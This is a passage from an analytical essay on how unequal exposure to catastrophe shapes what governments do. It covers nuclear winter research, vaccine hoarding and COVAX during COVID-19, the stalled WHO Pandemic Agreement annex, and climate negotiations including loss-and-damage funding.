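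The prospect of nuclear winter mattered most to countries that might have hoped to escape a war between the superpowers, such as China, India, Japan, Brazil and Australia. One study suggested that India could be freezing fifteen days after a war in July. A single day of frost could destroy Japan's entire rice crop.

This is what one would expect if exposure affects policy, because new evidence should matter most to those who had thought themselves safe. But most of these countries had no nuclear weapons to give up and could only put pressure on the countries that did, which they eventually tried. In 2017 more than 120 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, though no nuclear-armed country has joined it. Ross names the prospect of severe climatic disruption as an important reason for the treaty's support.

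Ahearne's explanation is incomplete. A leader who expects retaliation to kill tens of millions of his people may still hope to prevent it by striking first or building a shield, so he can learn something from nuclear winter. Sagan aimed his argument at that hope. American and Soviet planners had spent heavily on weapons designed to destroy the other side's missiles, so at least some of them still had that hope.

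### How strong is the science?

Newer models soon predicted less severe effects than TTAPS had. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model, which included the oceans' heat, produced much less cooling, and they judged the most apocalyptic outcomes extremely unlikely. They still expected serious damage to farming far from the fighting. The article mostly changed the forecast from a deep freeze to a ruined growing season, though sceptics treated it as a refutation.

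Research on nuclear winter almost stopped when the Cold War ended. It resumed in 2007 with studies of a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan, in which explosions totalling little more than one megaton cooled the world by about 1.25°C and cut rainfall by a tenth. The same scientists also used a modern climate model to re-examine a war between the United States and Russia. In their simulation, temperatures fell by 7 to 8°C and precipitation by 45%, and the effects lasted for years.

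The main dispute since then concerns how high the smoke would rise. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, repeated an earlier study of an India–Pakistan war using the same scenario and climate model. The original study had found cooling of up to 1.6°C. The Los Alamos team simulated the fires in more detail, found that much less soot reached the stratosphere, and reported no nuclear winter in any of its runs. Alan Robock and other critics replied that the team had modelled the wrong kind of fire, with too little fuel to represent a crowded South Asian city. In 2020 Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the original study.

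Ross points out that university scientists usually find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories usually emphasise the uncertainties. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons influences their judgment. Critics of the university scientists have long accused them of letting their desire for disarmament shape their findings. Livermore's result fits neither account well. Researchers can investigate how much fuel a city contains and whether a firestorm would form, whoever pays them.

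Congress asked for an independent assessment, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not side with any of the competing studies. The committee ran no models of its own. It found that the largest gaps in knowledge concerned fires and their smoke, and how societies would respond. It also noted that many older studies had assumed far larger wars than today's arsenals allow. It proposed four standard cases, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and recommended running several models on each so that researchers could see why the results differ.

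A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war expects to publish an assessment in 2027. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel. Interest is growing again outside government. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) collects papers from a workshop of scientists and policy specialists in Stockholm last June.

A leader who doubts that nuclear winter would happen still has reason to take the danger seriously. Suppose he thinks there is a one in ten chance that his own first strike would cause a famine that killed 100 million of his citizens. His country's expected loss is 10 million people, even if the enemy does not retaliate. He could dismiss Sagan's argument on scientific grounds only if he were almost certain that it was wrong.

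### Would everyone starve equally?

Nuclear winter would reach countries that took no part in the war, but it would not hurt them all equally. In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia and colleagues published the most detailed estimates so far. They combined models of climate, crops and fisheries and assumed that international food trade would stop. In their worst case, a war between the United States and Russia, more than 5 billion people would die, mostly from hunger. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion.

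Australia and New Zealand did far better than most countries. Australia would get nearly half its calories from wheat if trade stopped, and its wheat would grow fairly well in cooler weather. Xia and colleagues warned that both countries could expect many refugees. In 1985, Gertler had advised the United States to remember that the southern hemisphere would become the world's main source of food after a nuclear war.

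The inequality can even favour the countries that fight. In one of the India–Pakistan cases, with 27 million tonnes of soot, food production fell by 30% to 86% in the United States, Russia, China and other nuclear powers in colder regions. In India and Pakistan, the soot reduced it by less than 10%, because warmer countries can lose a few degrees and still grow crops. These figures exclude the effects of the bombs and radiation, which would make the war a catastrophe for both countries. But a government in Delhi or Islamabad considering only its own harvest would have less to fear from the smoke than one in Moscow.

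The superpowers may also have been unequally exposed. The CIA thought the Soviet Union might suffer more than the United States, because the prevailing winds would bring it American and European smoke sooner than they carried Soviet smoke to America. Soviet farms were also more concentrated and grew a narrower range of crops. An American official could have concluded that his country would end up better off than the Soviet Union, though the difference hardly matters when both countries lose most of their food. It might matter in a smaller war, where one side could hope to keep enough farmland to feed itself.

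Trade spreads the harm in other ways. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could raise food prices sharply and disrupt power, water and finance far from the explosions. These effects don't depend on how high the smoke rises, so the danger would remain even if Los Alamos is right about the climate. Countries would also be unequally exposed, since one that imports its food has more to lose than one that exports it.

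### Does knowing about it make people less willing to retaliate?

In January 2023, Paul Ingram of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge tested whether learning about nuclear winter affects public support for nuclear retaliation. He surveyed 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. They read invented news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said how the West should respond. Half of the people in each country first saw graphics about nuclear winter, based on the estimates by Xia and colleagues. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower among Americans who saw the graphics than among those who did not, and 13% lower among the British.

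These are relative differences, and fewer than one person in five supported nuclear retaliation to begin with, so a 16% reduction is only about three percentage points. With around 750 people in each group, a gap that small could easily be due to chance in either country alone. The result is somewhat more convincing because the difference was in the same direction in both countries.

The survey also suggests that most people know little about the danger. Fewer than one in ten in either country said they had heard much about nuclear winter from any one of the sources Ingram asked about, such as recent media, academic studies or the debates of the 1980s. Information could therefore change opinions, at least for a few minutes, but the experiment did not test whether the effect lasts. A leader under attack would also face pressures that no survey can reproduce.

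## Why did countries compete for safety in a pandemic?

Most governments could do little about a nuclear winter except complain to the countries that had the weapons, but in a pandemic every government can do something to protect its own people, though some can do far more than others. Countries had cooperated to eradicate smallpox, but when COVID-19 spread in 2020 they closed their borders, blocked exports of masks and competed to buy vaccines.

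Two beliefs could lead a government to expect to fare better than others. It might think it could keep the disease out, or contain the few cases that got in. Or it might think it could escape the pandemic by buying vaccines. Both are survival beliefs, but acting on them affects other countries differently. Closing a border leaves neighbouring countries about as exposed as before, while buying scarce vaccine makes other countries wait longer for doses.

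### Did the best-prepared countries do best?

In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases in Wuhan, three American and British organisations published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The average score was just over 40 out of 100, and the United States came first with 83.5, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*.

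President Trump read out the top of the ranking at a press briefing on 26 February 2020 and said, "Whatever happens, we're totally prepared" (White House, 2020). He may not have believed it. Earlier that month he had told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than a severe flu, and in March he told Woodward that he liked to play it down to avoid a panic. The briefing is therefore better evidence of how a government can use a ranking to reassure people than of how safe the president felt.

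The ranking was a poor basis for reassurance anyway. In *The U.S. and COVID-19*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, warned that ranking first did not mean being adequately prepared. The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. It ranked first among countries that were mostly unprepared, so its rank did not show that it was ready for the virus.

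*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the index scores of 36 wealthy countries with their pandemic results up to 15 May 2020.

| Country | World rank in 2019 | Score | Deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | 326 |
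| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 4 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 4 |

Abbey and colleagues also ranked the 36 countries on a combination of cases, deaths, tests and recoveries. The United States came 32nd and the Netherlands last. Some of the data were plainly wrong (New Zealand's recovery rate came out at 124%), but even without the recovery figures, the three top-ranked countries had clearly done badly.

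Later studies found more support for the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, the countries with higher scores had more deaths per head, perhaps because they were well connected and the virus reached them first. By the end of 2020 there was no relationship between scores and deaths, and by July 2021 the higher-scoring countries had fewer deaths.

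Age and record-keeping also distort the comparison. Rich countries have more old people, who were much more likely to die of COVID-19, and they record deaths more completely. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, therefore used estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) in 183 countries. When they adjusted for age, the correlation between index scores and deaths changed from slightly positive (0.11) to negative (−0.39), meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths.

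This does not settle the matter. The result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, and some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, as the GHS Index website notes. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 12 studies of the index and mortality. Seven linked higher scores to more deaths, three to fewer, and three found no link. (One study appears twice, because its result reversed over time.)

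The index probably measures something useful. But even a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the differences between countries, so a government could not infer from a high score that it would do well. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the index's rating of government effectiveness correlated much more strongly with deaths (−0.60) than the overall score did.

### Which countries kept the virus out?

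Some countries were right to think they could exclude the disease. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) covers 193 countries and territories and identifies five that clearly set out to exclude or eliminate the virus: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Over 2020 and 2021, after adjustment for age, these five had about 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than normal, while the others averaged 167 more.

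Geography helped islands, which averaged 65 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 194 in other countries. Among islands that closed their borders completely, those that stayed closed longer had far fewer deaths, while the length of closure made little difference elsewhere. Boyd and colleagues are cautious about crediting border closure, because in the 19 islands with data on corruption, its effect was no longer statistically significant once they took corruption into account. Well-run islands may have done well at everything, including closing their borders.

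The preparedness ranking largely missed this advantage. Antigua and Barbuda scored 30 on the 2021 index but had fewer deaths than normal. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* notes that Fiji and Jamaica were among the countries rated least prepared, yet had almost eliminated the virus by June 2020. Countries also earned points on the index for not having restricted travel or trade because of disease.

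In early 2020, an American official and a New Zealand official could both have believed that their country would contain the virus. Only the New Zealand official would have been right, though neither could be sure at the time. The New Zealand official had a reason specific to the danger, since people can reach the country only by air or sea, whereas the American official had only their country's general reputation for competence.

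Even countries that correctly believed they were less exposed than others had that advantage only for a time. New Zealand kept its border closed to most foreigners for nearly two years, but it could not reopen safely until it had vaccinated its people. Like most other countries, it depended on vaccines made abroad.

### How did rich countries buy their way out?

Governments began ordering vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Anthony So and Joshua Woo reported in the *BMJ* that governments had reserved 7.48 billion doses by mid-November 2020. Just over half were for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's population.

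Countries had good reason to order vaccines early. The orders paid for trials and factories in which companies would not have risked as much of their own money, and buying several vaccines was sensible when most candidates might fail. Without that money, everyone would probably have waited longer. But this does not explain why a country with several working vaccines should go on to vaccinate its youngest age groups, and then give boosters, before nurses elsewhere have had a first dose.

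Governments also controlled what left their territory. France and Germany blocked mask exports in March 2020, while Italy was short of masks. In January 2021 the European Union began requiring permission for vaccine exports, and in March Italy used the rule to stop 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The United States made its manufacturers fill American orders first.

COVAX, short for COVID-19 Vaccines Global Access, was supposed to prevent this by buying vaccines for many countries at once and sharing them out by population. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, according to Itad, a consultancy that evaluated it. But the rich countries that funded COVAX had mostly made their own deals with the manufacturers, so it had to compete with them for doses.

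COVAX also relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. Health Policy Watch reports that when the Indian government stopped the company's exports in the spring of 2021, COVAX had to cut its target for the year to 930 million doses. It delivered its billionth dose in January 2022. By December 2021, 69% of people in high-income countries and fewer than 4% in low-income countries had been fully vaccinated, according to figures in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

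### Would fairer sharing have saved lives?

Watson and colleagues estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. If COVAX had met its target of vaccinating 20% of people in the poorer countries it served, another 156,900 people would have lived. If every country had instead reached the WHO's 40% target, 599,300 more people would have lived.

These estimates add doses to countries that lacked them without taking any from countries that had plenty. Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, kept the total supply fixed and moved doses between countries. They estimated that distributing vaccine in proportion to each country's adult population would have reduced deaths by 1.3 million by the end of 2021. Timing mattered a great deal. When rich countries in the model shared only after vaccinating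 everyone over 40, most of the benefit disappeared, because the virus had already spread widely in many poor countries. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*, which examined 20 poorer countries, found that getting the same number of doses, but as early as rich countries did, would have prevented between 6% and 50% of deaths there.

Moore and colleagues also found that full sharing would have raised deaths in high-income countries, which would have given up doses, by 22%, or by 16% if the world had vaccinated its oldest people first. Those countries could have avoided the extra deaths by keeping restrictions such as lockdowns for longer. Deaths worldwide would then have fallen by more than a third, from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, and many rich countries would have benefited too.

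That last result depends on the model's assumption that the dangerous Delta variant does not appear if fewer than about 35% of the world's people have caught the virus. Fewer infections give a virus fewer chances to mutate, but nobody knows what level is safe. A health minister in 2021 would have had to ask voters for months of extra restrictions for a benefit that might not come.

A government that bought vaccine early and planned to lift restrictions was right to think that its own people would be safer that way. The popular pandemic slogan "No one is safe until everyone is safe" was mostly wrong about deaths in rich countries in 2021.

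The slogan was more accurate about money. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* puts the benefit to advanced economies at $28 for every dollar they spent on vaccinating people in less advanced ones, because it counts the losses that an unvaccinated world imposed on everyone. But the $28 is shared among all the advanced economies. If they gain in proportion to their size, a country with 2% of their combined output would get back 56 cents for each dollar it spends, so it does better to let others pay. The United States, with roughly 40%, would get back about $11. Free-riding could explain why a small rich country gave little, but it is a weak explanation for the United States.

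### Why did Indonesia stop sharing flu samples?

Poorer countries had expected this. For decades, countries had sent flu samples to a WHO network of laboratories without asking for anything in return. The laboratories used the samples to track the virus and passed suitable strains to vaccine companies. In early 2007 Indonesia, which was suffering more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, said it would stop sending samples.

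Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. She objected that Indonesia would supply the virus and then be unable to afford the vaccine, or to get any once rich countries had placed their orders.

The refusal increased the danger for everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists can't spot a dangerous mutation in a sample they don't have. The American diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the writer Laurie Garrett condemned it for this reason. But Indonesia had reason to think cooperation would mostly protect other people. A country that expects to bear the losses while others get the protection has little to bargain with except its samples. The exposed players in Mahajan and colleagues' experiment may have rejected good offers out of a similar fear of exploitation.

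Distrust and domestic politics also played a part, and may have made the refusal longer and more strident. Supari later suggested that the United States might use the samples to make weapons, and standing up to foreign powers was popular at home. But the complaint was sound, as the next pandemic showed. When H1N1 swine flu spread in 2009, rich countries had already claimed most of the vaccine, and Australia made its manufacturer supply Australians before exporting to the United States.

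In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a deal for pandemic flu. Countries share their flu virus samples, and companies that use them contribute money and promise the WHO part of the vaccines or other products they make in a pandemic. The deal does not cover other viruses, so it did not help with Covid-19 in 2020.

### What happened to the Pandemic Agreement?

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. It extends the flu bargain to other diseases. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make about 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, and donate at least half of that.

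The members left the details to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". In their resolution, they told a working group to deliver the annex by May 2026 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). The group missed the deadline, and on 1 May it agreed to ask for more time (WHO, 2026). The members then gave it until May 2027. No country can sign the agreement until the members adopt the annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

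The main dispute is over whether companies must sign binding contracts before they get access to samples and sequences. Many developing countries want this requirement. Several richer countries with large drug industries prefer fewer obligations on companies and open access, which they say speeds up research. Each side fears, as Indonesia did in 2007, that it will hand over what it has and get nothing back.

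Nobody knows where the next pandemic will start, which makes it easier for countries to agree now. But everyone has a good idea of which countries will have the vaccine factories. The drug industry also gives some governments a reason to resist an agreement, regardless of how exposed they feel.

In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing basic questions, such as which laboratories and databases would take part and whether the annex should cover flu. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports growing agreement and says some delegations saw no reason to rush. Ramakrishnan's organisation, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries, which would lose bargaining power if they signed a weak annex in a hurry. One of the agreement's architects was more worried about delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement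 Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

In November, Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had helped lead the original negotiations, returned to help lead the talks on the annex (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That month the members again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

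The United States will not be part of the Pandemic Agreement. Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that American negotiators took no part in the final talks on the agreement. In his order, Trump blamed the WHO for mishandling COVID-19 and giving in to political pressure from its members, and complained that the United States paid far more than China.

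Those are complaints about trust and cost. More than a million Americans had died of COVID-19, so it would be odd to attribute the withdrawal mainly to a belief that the country was safe. The government may still think the country can protect itself better alone. It has since negotiated health agreements with individual African countries and sought access to their pathogen samples as part of those agreements. If enough countries accept such terms, the more exposed countries will have given up the only thing they could have used to bargain as a group.

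### Were governments protecting themselves or answering to voters?

Exposure may have little to do with why countries competed. Foreigners don't vote, so an elected government may put its own citizens first however exposed it feels. "I'm not the President of other countries," Trump said at the briefing in February 2020. Joe Biden, his political opponent, also promised that Americans would get vaccines before the United States helped others.

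Most of what governments did with vaccines in 2021 fits both explanations. Rich countries gave doses away mainly after they had offered vaccines to their own adults, when their people were safer and their voters were satisfied. But the voter explanation is simpler, and it doesn't require anyone to have been mistaken. Moore and colleagues' results suggest that a well-informed government that wanted to lift restrictions and cared only about its own people's lives would have kept the doses.

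The explanation is less useful for early 2020, because voters gained nothing when governments were slow to buy masks and tests. Complacency about containing the virus explains that delay better, though governments also had an economic reason to put off drastic measures.

India comes closest to separating the effects of danger and loyalty to voters. In January 2021, when cases were falling, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the World Economic Forum that India had saved humanity from a disaster by containing the virus. His government let companies send tens of millions of vaccine doses abroad. Then the Delta wave struck, and the government stopped most exports. The government and voters were the same throughout, so loyalty to voters can explain the change only in combination with the danger.

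India's case also suggests that feeling safe does not always make a country less cooperative. The Indian government was more generous with vaccine because it felt safe enough to spare the doses. The harm came from its failure to order enough for its own people, and other countries suffered too when the exports stopped. A government that feels safe may be unwilling to pay for prevention but willing to share protection that it does not expect to need.

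Australia in early 2021 is evidence for the opposite view. It had almost no COVID-19, so its people could have waited for vaccines more safely than most. It still objected when Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia, although thousands of Italians were dying of the disease every week. The Australian government seems to have been answering to its voters. But Australia needed vaccines before it could reopen, so it had only postponed its exposure to the virus.

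Doses that a government could not use at home give a clearer test of whether governments kept vaccines because of voters or because of the danger. In early 2021 the United States held millions of doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which its regulator had not authorised. Voters would have lost almost nothing if the government had given these doses away, so a government worried only about voters had little reason to keep them. A government worried about the danger might have kept them in case its other vaccines failed. In March the United States lent about 4 million doses to Mexico and Canada, whose outbreaks were the most likely to spread to it, and in April it offered up to 60 million to the world. This fits the exposure explanation somewhat better, though governments also do favours for neighbours for diplomatic reasons.

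Surveys could test whether voters' willingness to share doses depends on their own exposure. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that an outbreak abroad might produce a variant that reaches them, then ask everyone how many doses their country should give away. If the warning made no difference, voters would be putting their own country first regardless of the danger. If it made them more willing to share, a government that followed its voters would be responding to exposure indirectly. Cabinet papers would be even better evidence, because they could show whether ministers who decided to keep doses were discussing future infections or the next election.

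## How does unequal vulnerability affect climate bargaining?

Rich countries could buy most of the protection they needed from COVID-19 within about a year. No country can buy protection from climate change that quickly, but many rich countries expect to suffer less from it than poor countries will, and some cold countries may gain. Greenhouse gases spread through the whole atmosphere, so when one country cuts its emissions, most of the benefit goes to others.

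Unequal exposure helps explain which governments demand strict limits on emissions. It explains much less about which governments accept them, because acceptance also depends on what the limits would cost and who would pay.

### Four types of state

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta argue that a government's position in environmental talks depends on how badly the pollution would damage its country and how much reducing it would cost. They first published this theory in 1994 and summarise it in *National Self-interest* (2002).

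| | Cutting pollution is cheap | Cutting pollution is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher | Intermediate |
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander | Dragger |

Pushers are expected to demand the strictest rules and draggers to resist them, with the other two types in between. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested this on the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and on a European agreement to cut the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain. The predictions were mostly right for ozone. For acid rain, only the pushers behaved as expected, and most of the other countries did little.

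A government can act only on the vulnerability it knows about. West Germany resisted limits on acid rain until the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their forests had suffered. Many people feared the forests would die off. They never did, and it is still disputed whether pollution cuts saved them or the alarm was exaggerated. Either way, the government changed its policy because of what people believed about the danger.

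The theory has done less well on climate change. Ian Rowlands applied it to 24 countries in 1995, using sea-level rise and harm to farming as measures of vulnerability. According to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 11 of the 24 behaved as predicted. Rowlands sorted countries into three groups, so random guessing would have got about 8 right and could easily have got 11.

Yasuko Kawashima's 1997 interviews in five rich countries fit the theory better. Interviewees in Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and Japan were worried about the effects of climate change, while the Americans emphasised the cost of cutting emissions. Of the five countries, Kawashima classed only the United States as a laggard. But she found that political leaders in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence about harm or cost, and that Britain was partly responding to pressure from the rest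 of the European Union.

### Who emits and who is harmed?

The G20 countries, not counting the African Union, produced 77% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2023, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2024*. The least developed countries produced about 3%. In *Global mismatch between greenhouse gas emissions and the burden of climate change* (2016), Althor, Watson and Fuller found that 20 of the 36 highest-emitting countries were among the least vulnerable to the effects of climate change.

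In *Country-level social cost of carbon* (2018), Ricke, Drouet and colleagues estimated how much damage one more tonne of carbon dioxide does to each country. They put the world total at about $417, of which India bears $86, the United States $48, Saudi Arabia $47 and China $24. Russia, Canada and northern Europe benefit slightly.

By these figures, the United States is one of the most exposed countries, yet it bears only about 12% of the harm from its own emissions. An American government that cared only about Americans would pay up to $48 to avoid emitting a tonne and ignore the other $369 of harm, which falls on other countries. Even a highly exposed country therefore has an incentive to free-ride.

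The estimates for cold countries depend on a 2015 finding by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel that economies grow fastest at an average annual temperature of about 13°C. Warming should therefore help countries below that temperature and hurt those above it. Other researchers have found large losses almost everywhere. In 2024 Kotz, Levermann and Wenz estimated in *Nature* that climate change would make the world's income 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise be, with losses of about 11% in the United States and Germany. But critics found faulty data for Uzbekistan, and leaving out that one country reduced the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%. The three researchers retracted the paper in December 2025, although their corrected estimate for mid-century was still 17%.

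In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig compare economic output with global temperature instead of each country's own, because a hotter planet causes more of the storms and heatwaves that do the most damage. They estimate that one degree of warming lowers world output by 12%, several times more than most earlier studies found. If so, the United States would gain by cutting its emissions even if no other country did. The main weakness of this method is that the world has only one average temperature each year, so it is hard to separate the effects of heat from those of oil shocks and recessions.

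If Bilal and Känzig are right, rich countries that feel fairly safe are mistaken, and better evidence might change their policies. If the older estimates are right, those countries really are safer. Respectable estimates vary enough that a government can choose one that suits it.

### Islands, Russia and countries that expect to adapt

Small island states have the most to lose from climate change, but they produce less than 1% of emissions, so they have almost none to cut in exchange for other countries' cuts. They also have no money to pay for those cuts. *With heightened stakes, the world's small islands demand 'more action'* (Delgado and Fraser, 2026) quotes Tonga's prime minister, Fatafehi Fakafānua, as saying, "We just need more action." Ilana Seid of Palau, who chairs the Alliance of Small Island States, said that individual islands "have little leverage" but could speak loudly together.

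Russia is the usual example of a country that expects to gain. At a climate conference in Moscow in 2003, President Vladimir Putin mentioned the idea that a few degrees of warming would save Russians money on fur coats, and said that experts expected larger grain harvests. He added that Russia also had to think about droughts and floods, though this part is often left out when he is quoted. The government's first national adaptation plan, approved in 2019, also lists both dangers, such as thawing permafrost, and benefits, such as lower heating bills and easier Arctic shipping. In 2021 the environment minister, Alexander Kozlov, said permafrost damage could cost 5 trillion roubles by 2050.

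Official Russian statements therefore describe a country that expects both gains and losses from climate change, but its policy has been less balanced. Russia's 2030 target was to keep emissions at or below 70% of their 1990 level, and they were already below that, mainly because Soviet industry had collapsed.

Low exposure would explain this policy, but so would Russia's dependence on selling oil and gas. Saudi Arabia and Sweden help separate the two explanations. Saudi Arabia is one of the hottest countries and has a lot to lose from more heat, yet it has resisted limits on fossil fuels for decades. Sweden might gain from some warming but has long been among the countries asking for stricter limits. Saudi Arabia depends on oil and Sweden has hardly any fossil fuels, so the cost of acting predicts their positions better than exposure does. Norway fits neither explanation well, because it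 is a cold country that exports oil and gas and still gives generously to climate funds.

Wealthy countries can also reduce their exposure by adapting, for instance with sea walls and air conditioning, which produces something like a belief that they would survive. In July 2025, the US Department of Energy published a report it had commissioned, which concluded that warming would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. The report also said that American policy would have an undetectably small effect on the global climate, which is an argument for free-riding even if the damage were severe. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal to the report.

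Florida makes the same choice on a smaller scale. The state has spent more than $1 billion on protection against flooding and sea-level rise, and in 2024 it removed most references to climate change from its energy law. Florida's leaders evidently believe the sea is a danger, but they can protect the state with sea walls, and cutting its emissions would barely affect sea level.

Adaptation doesn't always replace prevention. About a quarter of the Netherlands is below sea level, and the Dutch have some of the best flood defences in the world, but Kawashima still classed the country as a leader on cutting emissions. Perhaps people who have to maintain dykes are less inclined to think they can adapt to any amount of climate change.

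### The dispute over 1.5°C

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the small islands and many poor countries asked to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The major emitters preferred 2°C. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

Half a degree of warming matters a great deal to an island that depends on its reefs. In a 2018 special report, the UN's climate science panel estimated that warming of 1.5°C would destroy 70–90% of tropical coral reefs, and 2°C more than 99%. When governments met that December in Katowice, Poland, most of them wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to note it. Russia might expect to gain from warming. Kuwait and Saudi Arabia certainly couldn't, but like Russia and the United States, they are large oil producers.

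In October 2026 the UN climate chief said that warming would inevitably pass the 1.5°C goal, according to PINA's *1.5°C overshoot inevitable, action must limit the damage* (2026). The High Ambition Coalition, a group of governments that campaigns for stronger climate policy, warned in *COP31 Must Respond to Overshoot* (2026) that a longer and larger overshoot would cause more irreversible loss. Large countries can replace a missed target with a slightly higher one, but a low-lying island may not be able to, because the 1.5°C limit was meant to keep it habitable.

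COP31, the UN climate conference that ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026, showed that exposed countries don't all want the same thing. The Turkish and Australian hosts proposed a "pact" without clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it. But many developing countries were willing to accept it despite its weaknesses, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). Its publisher, the Third World Network, campaigns for developing countries and blames the EU for the failure.

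Some vulnerable countries sided with Europe on fossil fuels, while others cared more about getting money and keeping the freedom to develop. If exposure had decided the outcome, the poor and vulnerable countries would have lined up against the rich ones. A poor country can be badly exposed to climate change and still find it very expensive to give up coal, which makes it an "intermediate" in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory.

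### Who pays for the damage?

Small island states first proposed an international insurance scheme for sea-level rise in 1991. Rich countries resisted anything resembling compensation, and the decision adopting the Paris Agreement states that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability. Governments agreed to create a Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage in 2022 and established it a year later (Thwaites 2026, *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker*). Contributions to the fund are voluntary.

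Full liability would make every emitter pay for the harm it did to others, so low exposure would no longer be an advantage. Each tonne the United States emitted would cost it $417 instead of $48, by the estimates of Ricke and colleagues. A country's payments to the voluntary fund don't depend on its emissions, so the fund may help victims but gives nobody a new reason to pollute less. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised, in a non-binding opinion, that states that breach their climate obligations may owe reparations.

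According to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), the Loss and Damage Fund had $250 million for its start-up phase, to be awarded in grants of $5–20 million, with at least half reserved for small islands and the least developed countries. By the end of June 2026 it had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, more than eleven times that amount. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* that board members from developed countries rejected a proposal at a July meeting to hold a fundraising event that year. The board set aside another $92 million for a first package of grants but approved none of them. Ruleta Camacho-Thomas of Antigua and Barbuda called the fund "woefully undercapitalized".

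The first award went to Nepal after a flood in August 2026. Awale reports in *Not the best climate for climate finance* that the fund provisionally approved $21.6 million in October. That is less than 0.5% of the estimated $4.7 billion cost of recovery, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal’s historic loss and damage allocation falls short of its needs* (2026). The board meets again on 15 December to consider the first package.

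Rich countries may be giving little because they feel safe, but governments that feel unsafe also give little to foreigners. In the laboratory game with an upstream landowner and a city, players who could not protect themselves got better results by paying those who could. Vulnerable countries mostly lack this option in climate bargaining. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta note that payments work best when they are small for the donor and large for the recipient, and Tonga can't offer a sum large enough to matter to the United States or China.

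### Could one country cool the planet?

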